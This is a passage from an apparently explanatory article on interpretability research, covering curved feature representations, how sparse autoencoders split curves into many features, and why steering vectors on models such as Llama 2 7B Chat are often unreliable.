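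But all 24 ways of assigning the four pairs to the four places pass every such test, even though they are incompatible. One groups the first fact with the fourth, for example, and another groups the first with the third. They all pass because the map itself creates the assignment. A linear map can't create any of them because it can't extract two independent variables from a one-dimensional hidden state.

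Linearity is also a sensible restriction because of how layers process their input. Garg and colleagues quote Elhage and colleagues' argument that a layer typically begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in one step. A powerful non-linear map might find information that the network would need several more layers to extract.

These arguments don't justify ignoring every non-linear code. The map must be restricted enough that it could fail, and linearity is one way to ensure that. The onion and spiral edits are restricted in another way. Their form is simple, all positions share the same few parameters for each unit, and rival forms of similar size do worse on the same task. Researchers who looked only for linear subspaces would have found nothing in the smallest GRUs, although those networks clearly stored the sequence.

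### What curves cost in practice

Many interpretability tools assume that each feature is one direction. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of sparse features. In one such dictionary, ten features covered the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how sparse autoencoders represent curves in general. Ideally, a small fixed group of features spans the curve's subspace and is active at every point, so that the activations serve as coordinates. Alternatively, each feature can specialise in one stretch of the curve. They trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. The autoencoders needed far more features to rebuild a curve than the curve has dimensions. To represent calendar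 years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, active every ten years, and others for the decade.

Someone who inspects these features one at a time sees separate detectors and may miss the quantity they describe together. In a test with colours, days and temperatures, grouping features that point in similar directions did not recover the curves. Grouping them by which ones are active together worked better. Bhalla and colleagues still consider this grouping a workaround, because some features respond to several things at once.

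They also suggest that curves explain why steering through a single feature is often unreliable. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with one feature vector for each day. Adding Tuesday's vector to a hidden state for Monday gives a point at an angle halfway between the two days and 1.8 units from the centre. This is outside the circle, in the region where Gupta and colleagues found the model's response least stable.

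A fixed steering vector for "one day later" works even worse. The seven steps around the circle sum to zero, so the average step is zero and adding it changes nothing. On a half circle with five columns, the average step is nonzero, but its cosine with the individual steps falls from 0.92 in the middle to 0.38 at the ends.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat (2023) on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between examples with and without the behaviour pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups lay further apart along the steering vector. Changing the wording of the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked similarly well.

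Braun concludes that steering vectors fail when one direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. A curved representation is one possible reason for the poor fit, but examples that differ in irrelevant ways would also worsen it, and nobody knows the shape of a personality trait in a hidden state. Structural position would be a better test, because researchers can measure its shape first and predict which steering steps should fail. They can also avoid fixed steps by replacing one value's average activation with another's, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the character count. This works on a curve of any shape but requires a separate average for every value.
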